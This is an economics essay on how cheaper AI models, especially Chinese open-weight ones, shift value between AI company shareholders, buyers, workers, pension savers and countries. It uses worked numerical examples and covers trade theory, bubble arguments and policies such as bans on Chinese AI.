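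Nvidia's shareholders lost $589 billion on 27 January 2025, but statisticians subtracted none of it from American GDP, which counts only production. American data centres could still produce as much as they could the Friday before. *Chapter 2* of the Bureau of Economic Analysis's handbook on the national accounts (2019) explains that capital gains and losses are changes in the prices of existing assets and don't change the real stock of those assets. The Bureau therefore counts dividends as personal income, but not changes in share prices.

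The machines and skills also remain after share prices fall. A data centre with 50,000 chips can do the same work after its owner's shares have halved, and the engineers know as much as they did before. If the owner goes bankrupt, its creditors will probably sell the data centre to someone who can use it.

The accounting rule doesn't prove that a loss is harmless, though. The Bureau also leaves natural disasters out of its measures of income and saving, and a hurricane that destroys a data centre makes the country poorer. The hurricane reduces the country's capacity to produce, while a fall in share prices by itself does not. But a fall in share prices can still reduce actual output if shareholders spend less and businesses lay people off.

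### A worked example

An AI company sells 100 units of work at $10 each, and each unit costs it $2 to supply. A rival's release forces the price down to $4, so customers buy 150 units. The company's profit falls by $500, from $800 ($8 on each of 100 units) to $300 ($2 on each of 150 units).

The buyers' gain is the increase in their consumer surplus, which is what they were willing to pay minus what they paid. They save $6 on each of the 100 units they were already buying, or $600. They use the other 50 units for jobs worth between $4 and $10 each. If demand follows a straight line between the two prices, those jobs are worth $7 on average, so buyers gain an average of $3 on each, or $150 in total.

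| | Shareholders | Buyers | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 units | −$600 | +$600 | $0 |
| The 50 extra units | +$100 | +$150 | +$250 |
| Total | −$500 | +$750 | +$250 |

The $600 is a transfer from shareholders to buyers. The $250 is new value, because the extra units are worth $350 to buyers and cost only $100 to supply. Because the company had charged $10, buyers left jobs undone that were worth $7 to them and would have cost $2 to do.

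If buyers had stuck to 100 units, they would have gained exactly what shareholders lost, and the country would have gained nothing. The example assumes a fairly conservative increase in sales. At the price elasticity of 0.7 that Zhang and colleagues estimated, the same price cut would have raised sales to about 190 units. Nagle and Yue's estimate that customers could save $25 billion a year includes no gain from extra use, because their simulation holds use fixed.

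The country gains the full $250 only if all the buyers and owners are based there. The $2 cost also leaves out research and training, which the company must pay for from its remaining $300.

Newspapers report only the shareholders' side of this. If the lower profit lasted forever, the company's market value would fall by $5,000 at a discount rate of 10%. The buyers' gain, calculated the same way, would be worth $7,500, but nobody trades it, so it has no market price.

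GDP can be misleading here too. If the buyers are households, their spending on AI falls from $1,000 to $600, so the industry appears to shrink. But when statisticians adjust for the lower price, they find that output has risen by half. The households also have $400 left to spend on other things.

### How much innovators usually keep

Customers get most of the benefit of most new technologies. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates how much innovators keep. Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a company earns from an innovation before competitors catch up. Nordhaus compared productivity growth in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 with the profit left over after an ordinary return on capital. This extra profit was about 0.19% of the value of the capital each year. He concluded that innovators had kept about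 2.2% of the total value of their innovations.

Nordhaus estimates that an innovator keeps about 7% of an innovation's value at first, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year. If an innovation is worth $100 a year to society, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while everyone else keeps benefiting. At a 10% discount rate, the innovator's share comes to about 2.3% of the total value, close to Nordhaus's own figure.

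Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average for a whole economy, which he inferred from total profits and productivity rather than from individual inventions. A drug company with a strong patent keeps far more than 2% of the value it creates, and an AI laboratory might too if rivals struggle to match its products. If Anthropic's $1.5 trillion offer price were 2.2% of the value of its innovations, those innovations would be worth about $68 trillion, or two years of American GDP. AI may be that valuable, but it seems more likely that investors expect Anthropic to keep an unusually large share.

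The personal computer is a less encouraging precedent for AI companies. In *Is Chinese AI the Remedy to Inequality?* (CounterPunch, 2026), Baker points out that Dell, the largest American computer maker, was worth less than $140 billion when Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion. Computers made people much more productive, but competition kept prices low, so most of the benefit went to users. Baker expects Chinese competition to do the same for AI.

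### Where shareholders' past gains came from

Share prices can also rise without the country producing much more. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) studies the value of American corporate shares per person, which grew by 7.2% a year after inflation from 1989 to 2017, or about sevenfold in total. The paper uses a model to estimate how much of that rise came from economic growth, from shareholders getting a larger part of what companies produce, from investors demanding less reward for taking risks, and from falling interest rates.

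| Source of the rise in share values, 1989–2017 | Part of the rise |
|---|---|
| A larger part of output going to shareholders | 40% |
| Economic growth | 25% |
| Less reward demanded for risk | 21% |
| Lower interest rates | 14% |

Shareholders' larger share came mainly at the expense of workers' pay. Between 1952 and 1988, stock values grew only a third as much as they did later, but economic growth contributed far more to the rise.

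If 40% of the gains came from dividing output differently, shareholders could lose much of those gains without the country producing less. But these percentages depend on the model, and the data end before the AI boom. Cheaper AI would also not directly return the money to workers, who bore most of the loss from the earlier shift. A price cut first helps whoever pays for AI, usually another company, and workers benefit only if that company raises their pay or cuts the price of something they buy.

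### Three reasons for a fall in share prices

A company's shares can fall by 40% because the company has lost economic rent, because investors had overvalued it, or because it has wasted its capital. Shareholders lose the same amount in each case, but the country's loss depends on the cause.

| Cause of the fall | What the country loses | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rents | Usually nothing | Customers |
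| Correction of an overvaluation | Wealth that was never going to arrive | Investors who sold earlier |
| Discovery of wasted capital | Labour and materials already used up | Nobody |

The worked example is a case of lower rents. K3, as one more good supplier, probably threatened incumbents mainly in this way.

An overvaluation is different because the company was never going to earn the profits investors expected. If investors expect $100 a year from a company that will only earn $50, they will pay about twice what its shares are worth. When they find out, the share price falls, but the country's factories, software and future output are the same as before. Someone who bought at the high price has lost money, but much of it went to the person who sold them the shares.

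In *Will Gravity Pull Down the AI Bubble?*, Baker thinks today's AI leaders could follow the example of Cisco, which makes internet equipment. Cisco's share price rose by more than 2,000% between the start of 1996 and its peak in 2000, then fell by more than 85% over three years. The company kept making useful equipment at a profit and the internet kept growing, but investors had overestimated how much of the technology's value Cisco would keep.

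A large fall in share prices is not always a correction, because the earlier price may have been reasonable. For example, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000 is worth about $100 before the draw and usually nothing afterwards. Pastor and Veronesi (2005), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, use a model to show that shares in innovative companies can rise and crash as if in a bubble even when investors behave sensibly. At first, nobody knows how productive the new technology will be, and only a few small companies depend on it. As the whole economy adopts the technology, its risks spread to everyone. Investors then demand a higher return for holding the shares, so prices fall.

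People who spot a bubble often sell early. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Baker cut back his investments a couple of years before the internet crash of 2000 and sold his Washington flat about two years before local house prices began to fall.

Wasted capital is a real loss to the country. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that turns out to be worth only $3 billion, the country has lost $7 billion of work and materials that could have gone into houses or power lines. That loss happens during construction, when the share price may be rising. The share price falls later, when investors discover the waste. Discovering it sooner is useful because the company can stop before it builds another data centre.

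A data centre can also lose market value without having been a waste. If a new method lets each chip process ten times as many queries, the price per query may fall so far that the owner earns less than planned, even though the data centre now does ten times as much useful work. The owner's loss is much closer to a loss of rent than to wasted capital, and it is roughly what investors feared after R1.

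Real falls in value usually have all three causes, and outsiders can't measure exactly how much each contributes. Idle equipment is the best sign of waste. Computing capacity was still scarce in autumn 2026, so there was little sign that companies had built too much. That could change as the data centres now under construction open.

### When a new technology lowers the value of old companies

Share prices may even fall because investors expect the country to become richer. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, used this idea to explain the long slump in American shares that began in the early 1970s. They argue that investors realised computers would transform business and that the large companies of the time weren't ready to use them. New companies would do so later, but investors couldn't yet buy their shares. In the model, new capital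 destroys the value of old capital only after a delay, but the old companies' shares fall right away because investors expect the loss.

*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the total value of American shares fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for about ten years. By 1996 it had reached 132%. Companies that were already trading in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. Much of the new value was in companies such as Microsoft, which went public in 1986.

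The usual explanation for the crash is the jump in oil prices. Hobijn and Jovanovic tested their own explanation by comparing industries, and found that those that relied most on information technology lost the most, while those that used a lot of oil did no worse than others. Households also saved less after the crash, which makes sense if they expected higher incomes later.

Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, raises a serious objection. He built a model of the whole economy that included only the good news about computers. In that model, share prices fell as far as they really did only if investment doubled and output grew strongly, but the American economy actually stagnated. When he added the productivity slowdown that older industries suffered at the time, the model fitted the economy much better, but it produced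 only a 20% fall in share values. The actual fall was about 50%, measured against the value of companies' buildings and equipment.

Peralta-Alva also doubts that old companies' share prices crashed because the companies were about to lose monopoly profits. If that were the cause, large companies should have become less dominant, and there is no sign that they did. New technology therefore probably explains only part of the slump.

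The theory still describes how a cheap AI model could lower the stock market's value while raising what the country will eventually produce, because the companies that benefit most may be private or may not exist yet. But American companies brought the computer revolution to market, while the newcomers behind R1 and K3 are Chinese.

### Baker's argument that a crash would help most people

Baker thinks most Americans would be better off if AI shares collapsed, a much stronger claim than that shareholders' losses are partly other people's gains. His *The Stock Market is Not Your Friend* compares a record stock market to a record wheat price, which is good for wheat farmers and bad for people who eat bread.

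He calculates that after-tax profits rose from an average of 6.6% of national income in the 1990s to 12.5% in late 2025. Giving the difference back to workers would raise pay by 8.8%. The table compares that raise with what typical shareholders would lose if the market halved.

| | Lower earner | Higher earner |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the wage distribution | 30th percentile | 70th percentile |
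| Yearly gain from an 8.8% raise | $3,800 | $7,800 |
| Households in this part of the income distribution that own any shares | 34% | 78% |
| Median holding of those that do | $15,800 | $67,500 |
| One-time loss if shares halve | $7,900 | $33,750 |
| Years of the raise needed to cover the loss | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The lower earner's raise should be closer to $4,200, because Baker seems to have added too little for health insurance and other benefits. This correction makes his case slightly stronger.

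Baker, in *The AI Bubble and Counterfeit Money*, also argues that an overvalued market does harm while it lasts. He compares bubble wealth to perfect counterfeit notes. People who hold it spend it, which creates jobs, but their spending also pushes up house prices and draws builders and doctors into serving the rich. He blames data centres for most of a 7% rise in electricity prices.

In *Why the Bursting of the AI Bubble Would Be Good*, Baker argues that after a crash, ordinary workers could spend more without causing inflation. Too little total spending in the economy leads to job losses, and too much leads to inflation. Rich people are now spending heavily, and a crash would reduce their spending. The government could then increase workers' spending by cutting interest rates and putting more money into health care, education and childcare.

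Baker is right that most people own few shares, and the worked example supports him when share prices fall because rents fall. But the pay raise he describes depends on reversing the whole rise in the profit share since the 1990s, which a fall in AI shares wouldn't do. Even if all of Anthropic's customers were American and passed on all their savings, a 20% cut in its prices would be worth only about $100 a year to each American household. If shares fell only because investors had become more worried about risk, nobody would get a raise.

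The bathtub argument has a different weakness. Most of the benefit depends on what the government does after the crash, and Baker admits that Congress may not act. He calls this obstacle political rather than economic, but it could still leave people unemployed. Higher taxes on large AI fortunes could reduce demand from the same source while letting the government choose when and by how much.

### Workers who lose their jobs

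The transfer argument compares the country before a price cut with the country after everyone has adjusted, so it leaves out people's losses in between, which can be large. Baker himself notes that the number of jobs took four years to recover after the mild recession of 2001.

His lower earner makes about $39,400 a year in wages. Six months out of work would cost this person $19,700 before any unemployment benefit, which is more than the $3,800 raise would add in five years. Electricians may find other building work quickly, but a specialist data-centre designer may have to move or accept lower pay. The benefits of cheaper AI are spread over millions of people, so each person's share would do little to make up for such a loss.

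These costs depend on the size of the crash. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, Baker (2026) estimates that losses of $30–40 trillion would cut consumption by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion a year, or roughly 3% of GDP. No cheap model has caused losses close to that size. He wants the government to replace the lost demand and to let failed AI companies go through bankruptcy, which wipes out shareholders but keeps the useful parts of a business running.

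A report covered in Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'* (2026) also describes AI investment as a bubble ready to burst, but is much gloomier about who would suffer. It urges lawmakers to protect working-class Americans from the damage. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Baker's optimism also depends on the government acting.

### Pension savers

According to the Economic Policy Institute's *The stock market is not the economy*, the richest tenth of American households own over 85% of corporate shares, and about half of households own essentially none, even counting retirement accounts. If American households lost $3 trillion on their shares in these proportions, the other nine tenths would lose less than $450 billion of it, or about $3,700 per household.

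That average includes some people who would lose far more than they could gain from cheaper AI. A 64-year-old with $300,000 in an index fund would lose $90,000 if the market fell 30%. She is about to retire, so higher wages would help her little, and she may need to sell before prices recover. After the crash of the 1970s, the market stayed low relative to GDP for about a decade. A 30-year-old has more time and can buy shares at the lower price. But if shares are cheaper because the companies have permanently lost rent, they aren't a bargain, because he is buying smaller profits.

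Baker answers that people who put their retirement savings into AI shares took a risk, enjoyed the gains for years and shouldn't expect others to cover their losses. This seems too harsh on people who never chose to bet on AI. Anyone who followed the standard advice to buy a broad index fund had more than a third of that money in eight companies by autumn 2026, most of them heavily involved in AI.

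Baker is more generous to people who bought annuities, which are contracts that pay a regular income in retirement. Some insurers have lent their customers' money to AI companies, and he considers many of the state funds that guarantee annuities grossly inadequate. He would let these insurers fail but have the federal government make sure customers received most of what they were owed.

Buyers in the worked example gained $750 and shareholders lost $500, so the buyers could have compensated the shareholders in full and still been $250 better off. Such a payment would not happen through the market, but a government could use taxes to help retired people who had lost much of their savings. This would cost far less than trying to keep share prices from falling, because over $85 of every $100 added to the value of shares would go to the richest tenth.

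## When the country does lose

In the worked example, a price cut from $10 to $4 left the country $250 better off because every buyer and shareholder lived there. Real AI companies sell to foreigners and have foreign shareholders, and a foreign rival usually takes some of their customers. The country's gain is then

home share of buyers × $750 − home share of owners × incumbents' lost profit

Suppose the rival takes half of the 150 units that customers buy at the new price. The incumbents sell the other 75 at a profit of $2 each, so they earn $150 instead of $800. They lose $650 of profit, compared with $500 when they kept every sale. If all the buyers and all the incumbents' owners are in the country, it still gains $100. If only 60% of the buyers and 80% of the owners are, it loses $70.

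| | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | +$450 | +$300 |
| Incumbents' owners | −$520 | −$130 |
| Rival's owners | $0 | +$150 |
| Total | −$70 | +$320 |

The world still gains $250, assuming the rival's costs are also $2 a unit. The home country loses because it had been earning so much from foreign buyers. The incumbents sold them 40 of the original 100 units at a profit of $8 each, or $320 in total. Afterwards the incumbents sell 30 units abroad at a profit of $2 each, or $60. Foreign shareholders bear a fifth of the incumbents' losses, which reduces the loss to the home country. With 80% of the owners at home, the country gains only if it also has more than about 69% of the buyers.

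The result also depends on who collects the rival's $150. If the rival's model is open-weight, American hosting companies can run it and keep the margin. If they served all 75 of the rival's units and were also 80% American-owned, the country would gain $50 instead of losing $70.

### Foreign customers and shareholders of American AI companies

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Foreign investors own very roughly a fifth of American shares. Sacra reports that government-owned funds from Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and that the Singaporean fund, GIC, jointly led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The second row of the table below uses these rough figures.

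| Buyers at home | Owners at home | Country's gain if incumbents keep all sales | Country's gain if the rival takes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | +$250 | +$100 |
| 67% | 80% | +$100 | −$20 |
| 60% | 80% | +$50 | −$70 |
| 10% | 0% | +$75 | +$75 |

The United States therefore seems close to the point where the gain turns into a loss, and the data are too rough to show which side it is on. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue in all of 2025, so its mix of customers may have changed. Amazon, Google and other partners handled about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales. American businesses that save money on AI may also pass some of the saving to their own foreign customers.

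The amounts are small either way. A 20% price cut by Anthropic would save its customers about $14 billion a year. If Americans were two thirds of the customers and 80% of the owners, they would save $9.3 billion as customers and lose $11.2 billion as shareholders. The net loss of $1.9 billion is about 0.006% of American GDP, not counting the benefit from any extra use.

### When a rival catches up in a country's best export

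A country can lose from foreign progress even in an industry where nobody earns any rent. Paul Samuelson's *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) gives an example with two goods. The loss comes from a fall in the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports.

| | Good 1 made per worker | Good 2 made per worker |
|---|---|---|
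| United States (100 workers) | 2 | 0.5 |
| China (1,000 workers) | 0.05 | 0.2 |

People in both countries spend half their income on each good. Without trade, the United States puts 50 workers on each good and makes 100 of good 1 and 25 of good 2. Samuelson measures real income by multiplying the two quantities and taking the square root, which gives 50, or 0.5 per American. American workers are better at both goods, but their lead is much larger in good 1, so with trade Americans make only good 1 and the Chinese only good 2. Each country makes 200 units and swaps half, so Americans have 100 of each good and their real income doubles to 1.0 per American.

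If Chinese workers become four times as productive in good 2, which China already exports, Americans get 400 units of it instead of 100, and their real income doubles again. If Chinese workers instead become 16 times as productive in good 1, which America exports, China can make four units of good 1 for each unit of good 2 it gives up. The United States faces the same tradeoff, so the two countries have no reason to trade. American real income falls back to 0.5, even though American workers produce as much per hour as before.

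Samuelson calls this example overdramatic and adds a milder one with a third good that both countries make. China doubles its productivity in that good and takes over the whole market for it. Some Chinese workers stop making good 2, which Americans import, so good 2 becomes more expensive. Americans get half as much of good 2 as before and the same amount of the other two goods, and their real income falls by 20.6%.

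Samuelson's article challenged prominent defenders of free trade, including Alan Greenspan and Jagdish Bhagwati (Lohr, 2004, *An Elder Challenges Outsourcing's Orthodoxy*, *New York Times*). Its arithmetic is correct, and the main objection is about how often such losses happen. Samuelson noted that trade had so far grown relative to world output, whereas in his two-good example it disappears. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014) tested the idea in a model of 75 countries and found that most countries gained more when China caught up fastest in its weakest industries than when it improved equally in all of them. Samuelson warned that a democracy's attempts at self-defence often amount to "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot", and he did not conclude that countries should protect their industries.

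AI seems to fit Samuelson's bad case only in part. China is catching up in something the United States exports, but American companies can use published Chinese weights and methods themselves, whereas American workers in his example learn nothing from China's invention. AI models are also a small American export so far. If a third of Anthropic's sales still come from abroad, its foreign sales are about $23 billion a year, less than 1% of total US exports.

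### Subsidies that win profits from foreigners

Brander and Spencer (1985) showed that a government can sometimes make its country richer by helping a company take profits from a foreign competitor. In their model, two companies from different countries sell the same product in a third country, and each chooses how much to produce.

Suppose two companies make the same product for $8 a unit, and the price in dollars is 20 minus the total number of units they sell. Each company sells 4 units at $12 and earns $16. One government then pays its company $3 a unit. That company expands to 6 units, its competitor cuts back to 3, and the price falls to $11. The subsidized company now earns $36, of which $18 is the subsidy, so its country is $2 better off. The competitor's profit falls from $16 to $9. If Chinese subsidies for AI work this way, the United States is in the competitor's position.

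The other government can retaliate with its own subsidy. If both pay $3 a unit, each company sells 5 units at $10, and each country earns only $10 after paying for the subsidy, compared with $16 when neither paid. Customers in the third country benefit. Eaton and Grossman (1986) showed that when companies compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the best policy is usually to tax exports, which makes both companies charge more. AI laboratories post prices, but they also commit to computing capacity years ahead, which is closer to choosing quantities, so it is hard to say which result applies. High profits may also attract new companies whose competition eliminates those profits, as Brander discusses in his survey, *Strategic Trade Policy*.

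The argument for subsidies works only if there are profits to win, and open weights tend to destroy them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that state support was helping to cover heavy losses at leading Chinese developers. While this continues, Chinese taxpayers are paying part of foreign customers' AI bills. China would recover the money only if its developers could later charge those customers much more.

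### Countries that only buy AI

In the worked example, a country with 10% of the buyers and none of the owners gains $75, no matter how many sales the incumbents lose. Most countries are roughly in this position, because they have no leading AI company whose profits could fall, and a cheaper model lowers the price of the AI they import.

Some countries are already using Chinese models in public projects. *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*, a *Global Times* article (Tao, 2026), reports that Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its latest regional model, and that Malaysia's communications ministry runs DeepSeek's model on servers in the country. But Singapore owns part of Anthropic through its state funds, so it would lose a little if Anthropic's value fell. Taiwan and South Korea could lose much more if a new model needed far fewer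 chips, because they export so many of them.

A country's gain doesn't reach everyone in it. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a foreign supplier. Companies in one industry replace all their low-skilled workers with AI. These workers look for jobs elsewhere in the economy, such as in care work, where the extra competition lowers their wages. The supplier can charge every company a fixed fee for access as well as a fee for each use, and both payments leave the country.

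The effect on the country's standard of living is the product of three ratios:

(old unit cost / new unit cost)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new income / old income)

Here α is the share of household spending that goes to the industry using AI, F is each company's fixed cost at home, φ is the foreign access fee, and σ is how readily consumers switch between companies' products. The first ratio reflects cheaper products. The second is below one if an access fee drives some companies out of business and leaves consumers with less choice. The third reflects changes in income, measured relative to prices in the rest of the economy. The formula also works for a single group of workers, using that group's own income.

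The table gives invented numbers for α = 0.3 and σ = 4.

| | Cheap AI | Expensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in unit cost | 30% | 10% |
| Access fee as a share of F | 0% | 25% |
| Change in national income | +1% | −2% |
| Change in displaced workers' income | −15% | −15% |
| Change in the country's standard of living | +12% | −1% |
| Change in displaced workers' standard of living | −5% | −14% |

Displaced workers lose even when AI is cheap, because lower prices don't make up for their lower wages. If the AI supplier then raises its price, these workers lose again, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm." The higher price doesn't bring their jobs back as long as AI remains cheaper than hiring them, because companies keep using it and charge more for their products.

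If the supplier raised its fees too far, companies would return to human workers, who have become cheaper to hire. In the economic model, a monopolist usually charges as much as it can without reaching that point. If a regulator caps one of the two fees, the supplier raises the other. A free model of similar quality limits both fees, and Athey and Scott Morton include open models among the things that could restrain a dominant supplier.

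The model is deliberately simple, and nobody has fitted it to data. It assumes that a company adopting AI no longer needs any low-skilled workers, but most companies still use AI lightly. It still gives good reason to keep AI cheap and also help displaced workers. Athey and Scott Morton suggest training and more public spending on teaching, nursing and care. They also note that the model can be a useful approximation for a country that owns its AI companies if few people there share in the profits, as in the United States.

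### Tax revenue

When an AI company's profits fall, it pays less tax. At the American federal rate of 21%, the government would collect about $137 less on the $650 of lost profit. Most of this is already counted in the country's loss, because it would have come out of American shareholders' profits. Only the tax on foreign shareholders' profits, about $27, is an additional loss. It raises the loss from $70 to $97 for the country with 60% of the buyers and 80% of the owners.

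The government gets some of the money back, because businesses that pay less for AI make larger taxable profits. If American businesses bought all the AI used at home and kept the whole $450 benefit as profit, they would pay about $95 more in tax, which would reduce the government's net loss to about $42.

An AI laboratory also owes little tax until it makes a profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a price war would do little to reduce its corporate tax for now. Profitable companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet matter much more for tax revenue. Capital gains taxes would fall sooner, since people pay them when they sell shares at a profit, but this too mostly shifts the loss from American shareholders to the American government.

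### The incentive to fund research

Suppose a laboratory can spend $10 billion on a new model that will earn $5 billion a year for three years. At a discount rate of 10%, those earnings are worth $12.4 billion today, so the model is worth developing. But if the laboratory expects a rival to match the model after a year and end its earnings, those earnings are worth only $4.5 billion. The laboratory won't develop it, and customers will be left with older models. Athey and Scott Morton also warn that pushing rents down too far could discourage investment in frontier AI.

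The problem is worse if the rival got its abilities by copying. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese laboratories could not fully replace American research that they had made unprofitable. But Americans also learn from Chinese work. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told Tao that Silicon Valley engineers had reused DeepSeek's code directly. American laboratories can do some of their research more cheaply as a result.

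Competition can also give a laboratory more reason to invest. If a rival is about to match its best model, the laboratory can keep charging a high price only by making a better one. Taboga found that American laboratories responded to K3 with quick releases. According to Sacra, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same period a year later. Part of that spending was for serving customers, but there is no sign that Chinese competition has made Anthropic cut back.

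This evidence comes from a period when investors were willing to provide enormous sums. A laboratory that can't raise money after a crash may have to cut research that would eventually pay off. Weaker research incentives could therefore be the most important loss in the long run, but so far the evidence doesn't show that this loss is happening.

### Dependence on a foreign supplier

A foreign supplier could charge little until customers depended on it, and then raise its prices or cut customers off. The House committees compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone networks. American carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying Huawei equipment after a 2012 security warning because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

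There are some early signs that the terms for using Chinese AI models are tightening. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of exporting cheap technology to create lasting dependence. Replacing a model could take months. Companies may not know which products contain a Chinese model, because developers can adapt and rename it.

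Even so, a company can save a lot of money with a cheap supplier that later becomes expensive. Suppose a company spends $3 million a year on an American model, switches to one that costs a tenth as much, and has to switch back after two years. It saves $5.4 million, or $4.4 million if each switch costs $500,000. It could also keep using the weights it had downloaded while it looked for a new supplier.

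A country can lose from cheap foreign AI if it has no good domestic supplier to return to. Athey and Scott Morton warn that it may lose skills and organisations that are expensive to rebuild, which would weaken its bargaining position. A hostile government that controls the supplier might also care more about damaging the country than about making money. The United States is far from losing its AI industry, so this danger is much greater for countries without their own AI laboratories. Their alternative to a Chinese supplier is usually an American one, which could also raise prices or cut access, as the outage of two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026 showed.

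Some of the security risks extend to companies that don't use the model. The committees report that someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model, which is good at breaking into computer systems. An attacker could then use it against a bank, for example.

### Who would pay for a ban

In July 2026, the American government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI, according to Cooper's Engadget article *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (2026). Later that month, a senior Republican senator urged the administration to adopt a coordinated strategy, IANS reported in *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026).

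A ban would probably make the country's loss larger. Suppose the country in the worked example has 60% of the buyers and 80% of the incumbents' shareholders, and it bans the rival's model. If the incumbents can then charge $10 at home again, they sell 60 units there and make a profit of $480. Without the ban, they would have sold 45 units at home and made $90. The ban raises their profit by $390, and $312 of that goes to home shareholders. But it costs home buyers $450, so the country's total loss grows by $138, from $70 to $208.

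A ban on the cheaper model fails because it can't restore the profits from foreign buyers, who can still choose that model. It only moves money from AI users at home to shareholders, including foreign ones. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other, so prices might not return to their old level, in which case the ban would move less money from buyers to shareholders.

American companies disagree less about open models than one might expect. In July 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, although both sell closed models. According to Axios, Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open models and described less capable ones as "a public good". He said stopping American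 companies from using Chinese models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals.

Amodei instead wants tighter limits on the advanced chips that authoritarian governments can buy. This would make it harder for Chinese labs to compete, but chip designers would lose sales and their shareholders would lose money. Both sides' positions fit their commercial interests reasonably well, since Nvidia sells more chips when models spread and Anthropic benefits when its rivals lack computing power.

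### Limits on government use

A ban that covers only government agencies costs the country much less than one that also covers private customers. Private customers can still buy the foreign model, so American companies have to keep competing on price, and agencies also get the lower price. The government loses only the difference in quality or price between the foreign model and the best permitted alternative.

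The Department of Homeland Security published such an order on 19 October 2026. It told 102 federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, including other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology, and to remove them from their systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. No agency was publicly known to be using DeepSeek, so the direct cost is probably very small.

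*DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the government's reasoning was partly that China could obtain sensitive data because DeepSeek's servers are there. That concern applies only to DeepSeek's own service, although a copy of the model on a government computer could still contain hidden flaws. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching national security too far.

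The October order covers only DeepSeek, so it does not apply to Moonshot's K3. A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, as introduced in Congress in June 2025, would have the government keep a public list of AI made by companies from China and other foreign adversaries, and would bar federal agencies from buying or using anything on the list without an exemption. The bill lapses if it has not become law by early January 2027, when this Congress ends.

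Neither the order nor the bill stops private companies from using Chinese models. The House committees' report, published on 20 November, described such use as widespread and hard to track. Its recommendations include finding out which models are running where. Companies would have to do some paperwork, but they could then remove a dangerous model much faster.

### Support for American open models

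The House committees also want an American alternative. They found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with Chinese ones on both price and performance. If an American open model took the foreign rival's sales in the worked example, the country would gain $50 instead of losing $70, so supporting such a model would be worth up to $120 to the country. Buyers would keep their low prices, but the incumbents' shareholders would lose as much as before.

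Nvidia is already paying for one. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Tao, it agreed in August 2026 to spend $6 billion to license technology from the start-up Poolside and to hire more than 100 of its engineers. It would also invest $1 billion in Poolside. Nvidia's shareholders bear the cost in the hope that the company will sell more chips.

Public money makes less sense for a model that Nvidia would have paid for anyway. But Chen thinks Nvidia could lose interest once the pressure from Chinese models eases, and it has little reason to support a model that runs best on a competitor's chips. A government could instead pay for things that help every open model, such as security tests and public data. Taxpayers would pay for this, and any company that uses AI could benefit.
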